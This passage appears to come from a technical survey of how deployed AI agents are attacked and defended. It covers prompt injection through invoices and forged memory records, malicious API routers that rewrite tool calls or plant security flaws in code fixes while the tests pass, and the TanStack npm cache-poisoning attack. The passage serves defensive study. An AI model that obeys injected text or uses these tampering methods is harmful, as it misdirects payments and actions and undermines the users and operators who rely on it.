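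xAI described this as a fault in an update, and there is no sign of an attacker. Yet when Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that line in the history of xAI's published prompts, it was not there. People who had been watching the repository could not have seen the instruction that xAI later blamed. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each prompt automatically on deployment. This would prevent accidental gaps, although outsiders would still be relying on xAI to publish what it ran.

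Most large AI companies published less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) reported that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts but found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic's published prompts covered its website and mobile apps but not its API, and omitted descriptions of some of the model's tools. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products, which conflicts with the institute's earlier finding about xAI.

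Outsiders can look for a mismatch by asking the model for its prompt, as Grok's users did in February, but the answer may be incomplete or come from another source. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, appeared to have extracted its prompt, but Willison noted that the model might have found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4 on the web.

A statistical comparison does not rely on the model's account of itself. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a test called Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues introduced. The tester puts the same questions, several times each, to the live service and to a copy of the model running the published prompt. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averages the lists for each source. If the averages are a and b, their similarity is

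s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The tester then pools the answers to each question, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates s, and repeats this many times. If the random groups are rarely as dissimilar as the real ones, the two prompts probably differ. But failing to find a difference does not prove that the prompts are the same. The February instruction affected a narrow subject, so a tester who asked nothing about Musk, Trump or misinformation could easily have missed it.

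*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that outside observers generally cannot determine what a deployed system is running, and proposes that the server provide signed evidence of its model and active settings. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar design that also covers the prompt. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine. At start-up, the processor computes a digest of the program, the model's weights and the prompt template. It signs the digest together with the time and a fresh random number, which prevents reuse of an old report. An independent verifier compares the digest with a list of approved digests that the operator has already published. The verifier would therefore detect an unpublished prompt before the system evaluated anything.

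The processor's measurement has to include the prompt. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system in which the processor measures a safety filter at start-up, before the developer's agent loads. The resulting proof shows that the filter ran but does not identify the agent's instructions.

By late 2026, no large provider appeared to offer users proof that a live chat service was running its published prompt. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two services through which companies rent models, offered the hardware-protected execution that could support such proof through its API. Both companies rent out the protected hardware itself, so an operator that runs its own model could build such a check. But a customer who rents Gemini through Vertex AI has to trust Google about what is running.

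## Signed prompts and hostile text in genuine documents

Proof that a service is running its published system prompt would not show that the model follows that prompt. An outsider can use prompt injection to redirect the model with text in a document it reads, without stealing a credential or changing anything the operator controls.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

Databases have long had a similar weakness, known as SQL injection. A program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database always treats the text as a value.

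Language models have no separate channel of this kind. Before the model runs, software joins the system prompt, the user's question and any retrieved documents into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Markers show where each part begins. Leong (2026) explains in *Recognition Without Enforcement* that a model can recognize these markers, but that nothing in its architecture makes it enforce them and an attacker can imitate them. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but training does not guarantee that a model will do so for every wording.

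The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in a December 2025 blog post that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. It advised designers to limit the damage a misled model can do.

Leong, an independent researcher, used simulated agents that could delete files to test how models handle such text. In one experiment, the system prompt allowed the agent only to read files, the user asked for a deletion anyway, and Leong varied a record in the agent's stored memory. The models tried to delete files in 53 of 150 trials when the record contained a claim that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised. They never tried when the record contained a practical reason for the deletion or a prohibition on it, or when there was no record. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 attempts and GPT-5.5 made none.

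GPT-5.5 was vulnerable to other wordings, though. In a separate experiment, it never followed a record full of emphatic claims to system authority, but it obeyed a calm request to clear temporary files in 84 per cent of trials. A defence tuned to obvious attacks can therefore miss text that reads like a routine office request.

Asking a model to check for forgery before acting helps some models but not others. GPT-5.5 deleted files in all 150 trials without that instruction and in none with it, while GPT-4.1-mini deleted them in all 150 either way. Leong claimed in the first version of the paper, from August 2026, that GPT-4.1-mini recognised forged records and acted on them anyway. Leong withdrew this claim in an October revision because the scoring software had counted phrases such as "no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim" as recognition. The revision keeps the other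 results described here.

### A signature on every prompt

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) proposes leaving the model as it is and checking the actions it suggests. Ordinary software uses signatures and written policies to decide whether to carry them out.

Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to pay this month's invoices. The agent breaks the task into smaller instructions, such as "fetch the invoice from B", and each leads to a tool call. Rajagopalan and Rao call these derived prompts. In their design, every prompt is a record with five parts:

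P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

The parent is the prompt from which this one came, and the policy lists what the prompt may do. The last part is a digital signature over the others and some metadata:

σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K)

The signature is made with a hash function H and the agent's private key K, so nobody without that key can reword the prompt or loosen its policy unnoticed.

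Each derived prompt also carries the text and signature of its parent and of the root prompt, the manager's original request. Software can therefore compare any step with both. Each prompt stores the same amount of history however long the chain becomes.

Before a tool runs, software called a policy enforcement point checks the call. It looks up the caller's public key in a registry and verifies the signature. It then combines the policy sent with the call, the tool's own policy and the organisation's policy. If the combined policy denies the resource or does not list it as allowed, the enforcement point refuses the call. Otherwise, the tool runs and signs its result. The check happens before the tool runs and a failed check blocks the call, which meets two of the four conditions for turning detection into prevention.

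The agent signs the root prompt and the derived prompts with the same key. Hostile text in a document does not give an attacker that key, but someone who took over the agent's software might obtain it and sign a new root prompt with a looser policy. The tool's and organisation's policies would still apply, because the enforcement point fetches those itself.

### Why permissions cannot grow

A policy has a set A of allowed resources, a set D of denied resources and a set C of constraints, such as a maximum payment. When the agent derives a new prompt, the system works out its policy as follows:

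A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation)

D(child) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organisation)

C(child) = the strictest of the three sets of constraints

A derived prompt may use a resource only if all three policies allow it. Suppose the manager's policy allows the agent to read invoices and pay registered suppliers, denies access to payroll, and caps each payment at 1,000. The invoice-fetching tool's policy allows only reading. The derived prompt "fetch the invoice from B" can therefore read an invoice but cannot pay anyone.

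Rajagopalan and Rao write π(P) for everything that prompt P permits. This is the set of all pairs of a resource and an operation where A allows the resource, D does not deny it and the operation satisfies C. Their main theorem concerns any chain of derived prompts P₀ → P₁ → … → Pₙ:

if i < j, then π(Pⱼ) ⊆ π(Pᵢ)

In other words, a later prompt never permits anything that an earlier one did not.

The proof shows that a parent permits every action its child permits. The child's allowed set lies inside the parent's, so the parent also allows the resource the action uses. The child's denied set contains everything in the parent's, so the parent does not deny that resource. The child's constraints are at least as strict, so an operation that satisfies them also satisfies the parent's. Applying the same argument to each link extends the result to the whole chain.

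So if the root prompt denies the payroll file, no series of harmless-looking steps can open it. The proof uses only set theory and assumes nothing about the model, so the result holds even if an attacker wrote every word the model read. The signatures are there to stop an attacker from substituting a looser policy before the enforcement point applies these rules.

The theorem also shows how much a hijacked agent can still do. A prompt derived directly from the root may keep every permission the manager granted, provided the tool and the organisation also allow it. The theorem does not establish that the manager wanted a particular permitted action.

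### A chained record of what the agent has seen

An agent also keeps a running record of its conversation, its tool results and its unfinished work. If an attacker could insert a line saying that the user is an administrator, the model might believe it later. Rajagopalan and Rao protect this record, which they call the context, with a hash chain that the system extends after each step:

H(n+1) = SHA-256(H(n) ‖ σ ‖ result)

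H(n) is the current digest, σ is the signature on the call that authorised the step, and the result is the returned output. An attacker who inserted an entry would break the chain and would also have no valid signature for the entry, because no authorised call produced it.

Each context belongs to one named user or agent, and the system refuses updates from anyone else. Each call includes the context's current sequence number, which rises by one at every step to prevent replay. The context can also hold attestations, which in this design are signed statements that a particular step has finished. For example, a policy might let the agent use customer data only after an attestation confirms that another program has anonymised it.

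The design assumes that the model's answers reach the agent unaltered. If an API router rewrote an answer on the way, the agent would sign the resulting prompt like any other.

### The claim of 100 per cent detection

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100 per cent of attacks, with no false positives and 1.8 per cent overhead. They tested six categories of attack, which they describe as exhaustive: injected instructions, disguised wording, gradual drift from the original request, false entries in the context, chains of harmless-looking tool calls, and replayed prompts. They give one representative attack for each category and promise to release the full evaluation details once the paper is accepted. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how many attacks the system faced or how varied they were. Rajagopalan also has a commercial interest in the result, as an employee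 of MACAW Security, which makes the platform they built the system on.

In several of the published examples, the attacker asks for something the policy denies. In one, a document contains an instruction to search for a credentials file, but the policy denies access to every file with "credential" in its name. The enforcement point blocks the search even if the attacker splits the filename into pieces, because it checks the name after the software reassembles it. These tests show that the system blocks access to denied resources, but they do not cover attacks that use only actions the agent is allowed to take.

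Signatures do not help against drift, in which a request gradually changes its meaning while every step remains authentic. To detect drift, the system can optionally use a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how far the current prompt has moved from the root prompt. Rajagopalan and Rao call the score deterministic, but a deterministic score can still be wrong, and an attacker can search for wording that scores well. Their summary of the defences lists this check as advisory.

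In a companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) apply similar checks to tools and data sources. They report 100 per cent recall (the system caught every attack) and no false positives in 174 test cases. They say that the system enforces "intent", but they define this as compliance with the organisation's policies, so an agent that pays the wrong sum within its limit would satisfy the definition.

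### A genuine invoice with hostile text

Suppose the company owes 100 to B, a registered supplier. B sends a real invoice for that amount, but hides text in the file telling any software that reads it to pay 900.

1. The agent signs the manager's root prompt, "pay this month's invoices", with the policy described above.
2. It derives and signs "fetch the invoice from B". The enforcement point verifies the signature, finds that the policy allows reading and runs the tool.
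3. The tool returns exactly the file that B sent and signs the result. The system adds the result to the context chain.
4. The model reads the hidden text and follows it. The agent derives "pay 900 to B" from the root prompt and signs it.
5. The enforcement point verifies this signature too. B is a registered supplier and 900 is below the cap of 1,000, so the payment goes through.

An auditor who later recomputes the whole chain will find every digest and signature correct. The signatures show that the tool returned this file and that the agent requested this payment. The prompt's lineage traces the payment to the manager's request, but it does not record that a document caused the model to change the amount.

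Deriving the payment from the fetching prompt would have blocked it, because that prompt allowed only reading, but the correct payment of 100 would have been blocked too. The agent has to read invoices before it can pay them, so the manager's policy must permit both reading and paying.

Other attacks on the same agent would fare differently:

| Attempt | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without a key sends the payment tool an order | Refused | There is no valid signature |
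| A relay edits the invoice after the tool has signed it | Refused | The tool's signature does not match |
| Someone resends an earlier payment call | Refused | The sequence number is out of date |
| Someone edits the record of a past payment | Detected | Later digests do not match |
| Hidden text asks for the payroll file | Refused | The policy denies it |
| Hidden text asks for a payment of 5,000 | Refused | The policy caps payments at 1,000 |
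| Hidden text asks for a payment of 900 | Paid | The signatures are valid and the policy allows it |

The drift check might not help either, because "Pay 900 to B" looks like a natural step in paying the month's invoices, and the manager did not specify any amounts in the request.

### Tests of enforcement outside the model

Leong built a similar external check that used HMAC tags instead of public-key signatures, and tested it on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1,350 trials. The agents worked on real files, so Leong could see what they had actually deleted.

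In 750 of the trials, the agent's incoming record had a forged tag, altered content, an expired date, a reused serial number or no tag at all. The software rejected every one of these records before the model could read it, as proponents of the cryptography claim it will.

In other trials, as in the invoice example, a trusted tool had validly tagged a record containing hostile text. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone else tricks it into using its genuine authority. When the agent had no permission to delete files, the models tried 123 times and the software refused every attempt. When it had permission for one folder, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside that folder and failed every time. But when the hostile text named a target inside the permitted folder, the models deleted files in 31 of 42 trials. In a later run that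 allowed the models longer answers, they did so in 36 of 42.

These trials repeated a few texts on three models, so the exact rates may not carry over to other attacks. They do show that validly tagged text can lead an agent to take an unwanted action that its permissions allow, while the limits on those permissions hold.

The limits held partly because Leong's software looked up where each file really was. In 34 of the 83 attempts, the model named a link that sat inside the permitted folder but led outside it. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. The theorem about permissions does not rule out this kind of error, because it assumes the software correctly matches a request to the resource it will affect. Leong also found that a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the check for expired records, because its calculated age was negative. Leong has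 fixed this fault, which an attacker could have exploited only with a valid key.

If an operator tags only the agent's stored memories, attackers can still place the same text in a tool's output. Leong therefore recommends checking every channel that brings in outside material.

The paper's most impressive figures come from a separate test of 4,500 trials on the same three models, with 3,750 attacks and 750 harmless requests. Leong compared five levels of defence, each against 750 attacks. Without a defence, 18.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. Under full enforcement, none did, and the upper bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.5 per cent.

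Leong credits this result to source labels, not cryptography. The test software had already labelled where each message came from, and the filter blocked messages from certain sources before they reached the model, so the model could not act on them. The trials therefore tested a rule about sources and did not establish whether an attacker could forge a label.

Full enforcement also blocked every harmless request from a user or a tool for a privileged action, meaning a sensitive one such as deleting a file. If paying counted as privileged, an invoice agent under this rule would refuse the manager's own order to pay. The software in the 1,350-trial test was far more useful. It carried out at least one permitted deletion in 120 of 150 legitimate requests, or 144 with longer answers allowed. But it could make these deletions only because the agent had permission to delete, and hostile text could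 exploit the same permission.

### Narrower policies and signed payment mandates

Rajagopalan and Rao accept much of this criticism. In their first paper, they acknowledge that the design does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and they call policy writing its biggest limitation. In their companion paper, they write that the system supplies the mechanism and its users supply the policy.

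They can reply that limiting damage is valuable even when the model has been fooled. In the invoice example, the hidden text cost the company 800, but it could not open the payroll file or obtain a payment of 5,000. Leong's results support this, since no file outside the permitted folder disappeared in any trial. Training and filters offer no comparable guarantee, because a new wording may get past them.

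They can also reply that the company's policy was too loose. Under their design, the company could require an attestation from its purchasing system that each payment matches an order. B's order was for 100, so the enforcement point would refuse a payment of 900. This works because the purchasing system holds an independent record of the order and does not need a model to interpret the invoice.

Many tasks have no such record. If the manager asks an agent to answer customers' complaints, no database lists the correct replies in advance. Rajagopalan and Rao let administrators add custom checks for such cases, including language models that judge whether a request is safe. These checks can only add restrictions, so a faulty one cannot widen the agent's permissions. However, according to the companion paper, they may block legitimate work, and a model used as a judge can misread hostile text.

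Tighter policies also create more exceptions. The companion paper rules out overrides because they would break the theorem that permissions never grow. In an emergency, administrators instead create a temporary group with its own permissions and an expiry date. Someone still has to decide which permissions the group needs, often in a hurry.

Another approach is to have a person sign the action itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates for purchases that agents make on people's behalf. When the shopper is present, the agent assembles a basket and the shopper signs a cart mandate covering the exact items and price. If hostile text on a product page had changed the order, the shopper could notice before signing. An equivalent step would show the finance manager a payment of 900 beside B's bill for 100. The protection depends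 on the screen showing the true order and on the person reading it, and people are less likely to read each one when they have hundreds of payments to approve.

AP2 lets a shopper authorize purchases made while they are away by signing an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a maximum price. The agent then chooses a product and buys it without asking again. Suppose the mandate allows up to 200 for a pair of headphones, and a seller's description contains text that steers the agent to a poor pair at 195. The purchase meets the signed conditions, so checking the mandate would not reveal the seller's influence.

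## API routers that rewrite a model's answers

Signed prompts don't help if an API router changes the model's answer before the agent receives it. A router gives a developer access to many providers' models through one account, often at lower prices or in countries where a provider does not sell directly. The developer enters the router's web address in the agent's settings where the provider's would normally go. Each request and each answer then crosses two separate TLS connections:

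agent ⇄ router ⇄ provider

Suppose the agent is paying B's invoice for 100, and this time the invoice contains no hidden text.

1. The agent sends the invoice and a list of its tools to the router.
2. The router decrypts the request, chooses a provider and forwards the request over the second connection.
3. The model returns a sentence, "I'll pay B's invoice now", and a tool call, "pay 100 to B".
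4. The router decrypts the answer, changes the tool call to "pay 900 to B" and encrypts the result for the agent.
5. The agent's software pays 900.

Both TLS connections are intact, but the provider did not sign its answer, so the agent cannot tell whether the model wrote "pay 900 to B".

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that requests often pass through several routers in turn. The developer chooses only the first and cannot see the others, and any router in the chain can change a tool call without the rest detecting it.

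### Measurements of routers on sale

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. Nine routers, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into tool calls. The researchers also planted credentials as bait. Seventeen routers used the Amazon cloud credentials, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

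*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes the method. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it. They executed every returned tool call in an isolated environment and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call to use an attacker-controlled command or software package.

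Two of the free routers hid their tampering. One started only after the first 50 requests. The other changed tool calls only in Rust or Go projects, and only when the agent seemed to be running without asking for approval. A customer who briefly tested either router would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The counts are a minimum for these 428 routers, because others may have had triggers that the tests never set off, and the tests would have missed a router that copied credentials without using them. The counts also do not measure how common malicious routers are in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language markets and communities, two open-source programs accounted for most of the free routers, and the study left out enterprise services. The study found one malicious router among the 28 paid ones, which is too few to tell whether paid routers are safer.

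Even an honest router may pass traffic to a dishonest one. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, which became part of working routes between agents and models. The decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions belonging to other people. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval, so it would have run a command that a dishonest relay had changed.

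A smaller study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), tested 20 routers, which it calls relays, that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. It found no confirmed cases of injected code in 3,332 answers to requests for code and set-up instructions. If the answers were independent, this would put the rate of confirmed injections below 0.09 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but answers from the same router are unlikely to be independent.

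The two studies are consistent with each other. Wu and colleagues found their relays through chatbots' recommendations, community lists and web searches, and mostly chose services with an English interface that accepted a credit card or PayPal. They also sent single requests that contained no credentials, and executed nothing. These tests would not have triggered a router that attacks only when it detects an unattended agent or a valuable key.

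Wu and colleagues also found that four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls to requests that expressly forbade them. One relay produced 24 of these, and none recurred when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, and the researchers could not tell whether the relay, the provider or a conversion between formats had caused them. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36, while three relays reported more than 4,400. The relays may have added a hidden system prompt or inflated the count. At least one charged for the extra tokens.

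### Altered code that passes its tests

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, estimate that roughly 88 per cent of mainstream agents let users route their traffic through an intermediary. They surveyed the 60 applications most used on OpenRouter, a large routing service. Of the 25 to which the question applied, 23 (92 per cent) accepted a user's own credentials or a custom address. Both figures may be too high for agents in general, because applications popular on a routing service are more likely than most to support routing. The survey also does not show how many users use this option.

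Luo and colleagues tested what a dishonest router could do by attacking their own traffic on a relay they ran. After a model correctly fixed a software bug, the relay replaced part of the fix with code that contained a security flaw. The relay also had the same model rewrite its explanation to match the altered code.

They first tried this with five models fixing 12 bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. The bugs came from the benchmark SWE-bench. They checked each patch with the public tests that a developer would run and a hidden test for the security flaw. The hidden test found the flaw in 69.0 per cent of runs with tampering and 10.5 per cent without. The public tests passed in 51.7 per cent of tampered runs and 58.1 per cent of untampered ones.

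The paper's introduction describes the 69.0 per cent as cases "with public tests still passing", but its results do not support this. Only 51.7 per cent of the tampered runs passed the public tests, so at most 51.7 per cent can have both passed them and contained the flaw. At least 20.7 per cent must have done both (69.0 + 51.7 − 100).

The results are clearer on APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Among tampered solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7 per cent contained the planted weakness, while none of the untampered solutions did. Tests of this kind only check whether a program works correctly, so an insecure program can pass them.

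In a trial with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the relay changed a single function call. The change stopped Django from neutralising untrusted text before showing it on a web page, which could let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. The tests passed with all five models, and the agent reported a verified fix each time.

The altered line is still in the patch, where a reviewer who knows Django's security rules could notice it. Luo and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that nothing a developer routinely looks at would reveal the change. They also go too far in claiming that nobody can detect such tampering afterwards, since their own statistical test distinguished 54.2 per cent of the tampered runs from the model's normal output.

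In a separate experiment, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 400 malicious injections on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*). With only their built-in safeguards, all four agents had a defence success rate of zero. A list of approved commands and a second model that reviewed the answers each helped, but neither stopped every attack.

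Liu and colleagues found the same limit in a filter that blocks downloads from unapproved websites and installations of unapproved packages. In tests on synthetic data, the filter stopped every simple attack and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless commands. It stopped no attacks when the attacker placed the malicious file on an approved website. Such a filter checks what a command would do and cannot identify who wrote it, so it would have no basis for blocking a flawed line of code or a payment of 900 within the agent's limit.

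### Signed tool calls

Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the parts of each answer that trigger actions. In their design, sign-c, the provider's software computes

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

and signs b with a private key. Here s identifies the session, t is the number of the turn, q is the request, c is the set of tool calls in the answer, H is a hash function and κ puts its input into a standard form. A small program on the user's machine, called a shim, computes b again from the request it sent and the tool calls it received. The agent can act only if the two match and the signature is valid. If a router changes 100 to 900, H(κ(c)) changes and the shim refuses the payment before any money moves.

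The standard form is necessary because honest routers often reorder fields or change spacing, which would invalidate a signature over the raw bytes. κ keeps only the tool calls, in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. Signing a standard form goes against the advice in the IETF discussion to sign raw bytes. Luo and colleagues saw no false rejections in 694 honest answers, but their test covered only reordered fields and changed spacing, not streamed answers or conversion between providers' formats.

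The shim also signs each outgoing request, so the provider can reject any that a router has altered. Together, these steps add about 3 milliseconds to a call that typically takes nearly 18 seconds, an increase of 0.0167 per cent.

A router could remove the signature and pass the answer on as if the provider had never signed it. The shim therefore needs the provider's public key in advance, along with a record that the provider signs its answers. It can get both directly from the provider, or they can come with the shim when the user installs it. A user who downloads the shim from the router's operator has to trust that operator again.

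The signature does not cover ordinary text. A router could replace "I'll pay B's invoice now" with text asking the user to type in a harmful command, and every check would still pass. An agent also usually sends the earlier conversation back with each new request, so the altered text could return to the model as a prompt injection inside a request that the shim has correctly signed.

### Signed answers, streams and permitted changes

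*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that the provider instead sign the whole answer. The signed statement contains fingerprints of the request and of the complete answer, including its ordinary text. The client computes both fingerprints itself and compares them with the signed ones. A fresh random number in the request lets the client recognise an old answer that a router resends.

Many services stream an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and AEX protects a stream with a hash chain. Leaving out some fixed labels, the calculation is

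chain₀ = H(r ‖ e)

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ pieceᵢ))

where r is the fingerprint of the client's request and e is that of the request the provider finally processed. The provider signs the last value in the chain. If a router changes, drops or reorders a piece, the client gets a different value, and if the router cuts the stream short, the final signature never arrives.

A client that acts on each piece of a stream as it arrives does so before this check. AEX therefore allows signed checkpoints during the stream, which show how much of an interrupted stream is genuine. But a genuine beginning can still mislead if the missing part contained a condition such as "only after the manager approves".

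Some intermediaries have good reasons to change a message. A company's gateway, for instance, may remove personal data from an answer. Under AEX, the gateway signs a receipt that links the fingerprint before the change to the fingerprint after it, and the client accepts receipts only from intermediaries it trusts. A receipt shows who made a change but, Guan notes, not whether the change was correct or reasonable. A trusted gateway that misbehaves can still issue valid receipts.

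The client can also choose to cover only some fields of the request, which lets a router change the rest. The client learns that a request was altered only from the signed answer, after the model has processed the altered request. AEX does not establish which model ran or whether the provider added hidden instructions.

A complete answer requires one signature, and streaming adds two hash computations per piece. Guan tested a prototype against a simulated provider, so its overhead in a live service is unknown.

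### Routers in attested hardware

Neither kind of signature stops a router from copying the secrets in a request, though sign-c has an optional layer of encryption that does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a router design that stops the operator from reading the traffic. Only a small program in a trusted execution environment handles the decrypted messages, and software on the client's machine checks the processor's signed measurement of that program before sending the request. The operator still manages accounts and billing, but outside that environment.

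This design needs nothing from the provider, which receives an ordinary request. In local tests, it added about 6 milliseconds per request. The client has to know both that the approved program is running and that it is harmless, so someone must audit it. The program is 851 lines long, which is short enough to make an audit practical. In a small trial, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults and had two coding agents look for them. One found eight and the other found all ten.

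The operator can still see how long messages are and when they pass, and can make requests fail. Xie and colleagues assume that the hardware is secure, and exclude physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing.

### Proof that a router followed its rules

Some routers choose a model for each question and add their own instructions to the request. Customers may accept this but still want to know that the router followed its stated policy, while the operator wants to keep the details secret. *VERIROUTER* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both concerns with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

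The operator first publishes values that commit it to its private rules. An independent auditor reads the rules and endorses those values. With each answer, the router sends proofs that the chosen model was eligible under the rules, and that the request kept the customer's messages and added only approved text. The provider signs a certificate linking the request it received to the answer it returned. The client checks all of this before accepting the answer.

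Producing the proofs takes an average of 21.92 seconds for the choice of model and 4.24 seconds for the rewriting. The customer waits only 4.08 seconds (about 14 per cent) longer per turn, presumably because much of the work happens while the model is answering. If the router keeps the same model for a whole conversation, the added delay falls to 0.11 seconds.

The proofs show that the router followed its rules, but the rules may favour the operator. If the auditor approves a line that promotes a sponsor's products, the router can add it and prove that it was allowed to. Yao and colleagues assume that providers are honest and do not collude with the router.

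The four designs differ in how they handle a dishonest operator:

| The operator tries to | sign-c | AEX | AEGIS | VeriRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a tool call | Shim refuses it | Client detects it | Operator has no access | Client refuses it |
| Change ordinary text | Goes unnoticed | Client detects it | Operator has no access | Client refuses it |
| Change the request | Provider refuses it | Client detects it with the answer, if the signature covers that field | Operator has no access | Client refuses the answer unless the rules allow the change |
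| Resend an old answer | Shim refuses it | Client detects it if it sent a fresh number | Encrypted channel rejects it | Client refuses it |
| Copy secrets | Possible without the optional encryption | Possible | Operator has no access | Possible |
| Withhold the answer | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Provider signatures by late 2026

No large provider appears to have signed its answers by late 2026. Liu and colleagues knew of none that did when they published in April, and the October revision of *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* still describes signing as a feature providers have yet to introduce. In November, Wu and colleagues wrote that the ordinary relay services they had tested did not support signatures or attested forwarding. Luo and colleagues have sent a demonstration of the attack and a proposed fix to the affected companies, including Anthropic.

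Three of the four designs depend on the provider. VeriRouter's proofs cover only how the router chose the model and prepared the request. Without the provider's certificate, a router could do both correctly and then rewrite the answer. A router operator could adopt AEGIS without the provider, but a dishonest operator has little reason to.

A developer who does not need a router can connect the agent directly to the provider over a single TLS connection. If a router is necessary, the developer can require a person to approve each tool call, but that person would need to know Django well to catch the altered line in the bug fix.

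## Malicious packages with valid signatures: the TanStack attack

A developer who connects an agent directly to the provider still runs other people's code. The agent program, the library that calls the model and their dependencies come as packages from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. One package usually brings in many others, and some run code during installation. An attacker who publishes a malicious version under a trusted name can therefore reach thousands of machines at once.

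### How a package gets its signature

Maintainers traditionally publish packages with an API token, a bearer token that works until someone revokes it. Registries now encourage them to use trusted publishing instead, in which the service that builds the package proves its own identity. On npm, a release from GitHub goes roughly like this:

1. A maintainer merges a change into the project. This starts the release workflow, a script of build steps that runs on one of GitHub's machines.
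2. GitHub gives the running job a signed identity token, which names the repository and the workflow and soon expires.
3. The job presents the token to Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. Sigstore's certificate authority checks it and issues a short-lived certificate for a key that the job has just created.
4. The job signs a provenance attestation, a statement of where and how it built the package.
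5. npm accepts the upload if the identity token names the repository and workflow that the maintainers registered in advance.

Leaving out minor fields, the signature on the attestation is

σ = Sign(H(package) ‖ builder ‖ repository ‖ workflow)

An attacker cannot attach the attestation to a different file, because the digest H(package) would not match. Publishers also don't have to store a publishing key for months, so there is less to steal. But the identity token is still a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it until it expires.

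### The attack of 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. One of them, React Router, was downloaded about 12.7 million times a week, according to NewMaxx (2026) in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*. TanStack's *Postmortem*, written by Tanner Linsley and published the same day, describes how an attacker abused the project's use of trusted publishing.

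On the morning of 11 May, an attacker from outside the project opened a pull request that looked like routine cleanup. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built every pull request to measure its effect on package size. That workflow ran in the project's own security context, so GitHub ran the attacker's code without requiring a maintainer's approval. The workflow's author had foreseen some of the danger and given the job read-only permissions, but these did not prevent writes to the cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded components so that later jobs start faster. The attacker's code saved altered components there under the name that the release workflow would look up. Two minutes later, the attacker removed every change from the pull request and closed it.

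The altered components sat in the cache for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 UTC, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, and the release workflow loaded the altered components from the cache. The attacker's code then ran inside the release job, read the identity token from the machine's memory, and used it to publish directly to npm. The job's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but malicious packages had already appeared at 19:20. Another merge triggered the same sequence, and a second batch appeared at 19:26. In about six minutes, the attacker had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

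According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a public vulnerability record, npm authenticated the malicious uploads through TanStack's legitimate trusted-publishing arrangement. The attacker did not steal an npm publishing token or edit the release workflow. The short life of the trusted-publishing token did not help, because the attacker's code used it within minutes.

On each machine that installed an infected version, the malware collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. It then looked for other packages that the victim maintained and published infected versions of those too. By the next day, NewMaxx had reported at least 169 affected packages and 373 malicious versions, though counts varied between trackers. The affected packages included Mistral AI's JavaScript and Python libraries for calling its models, and guardrails-ai, a library that checks models' output. The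 monitoring company Grafana Labs faced a ransom incident. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

### The dispute over SLSA levels

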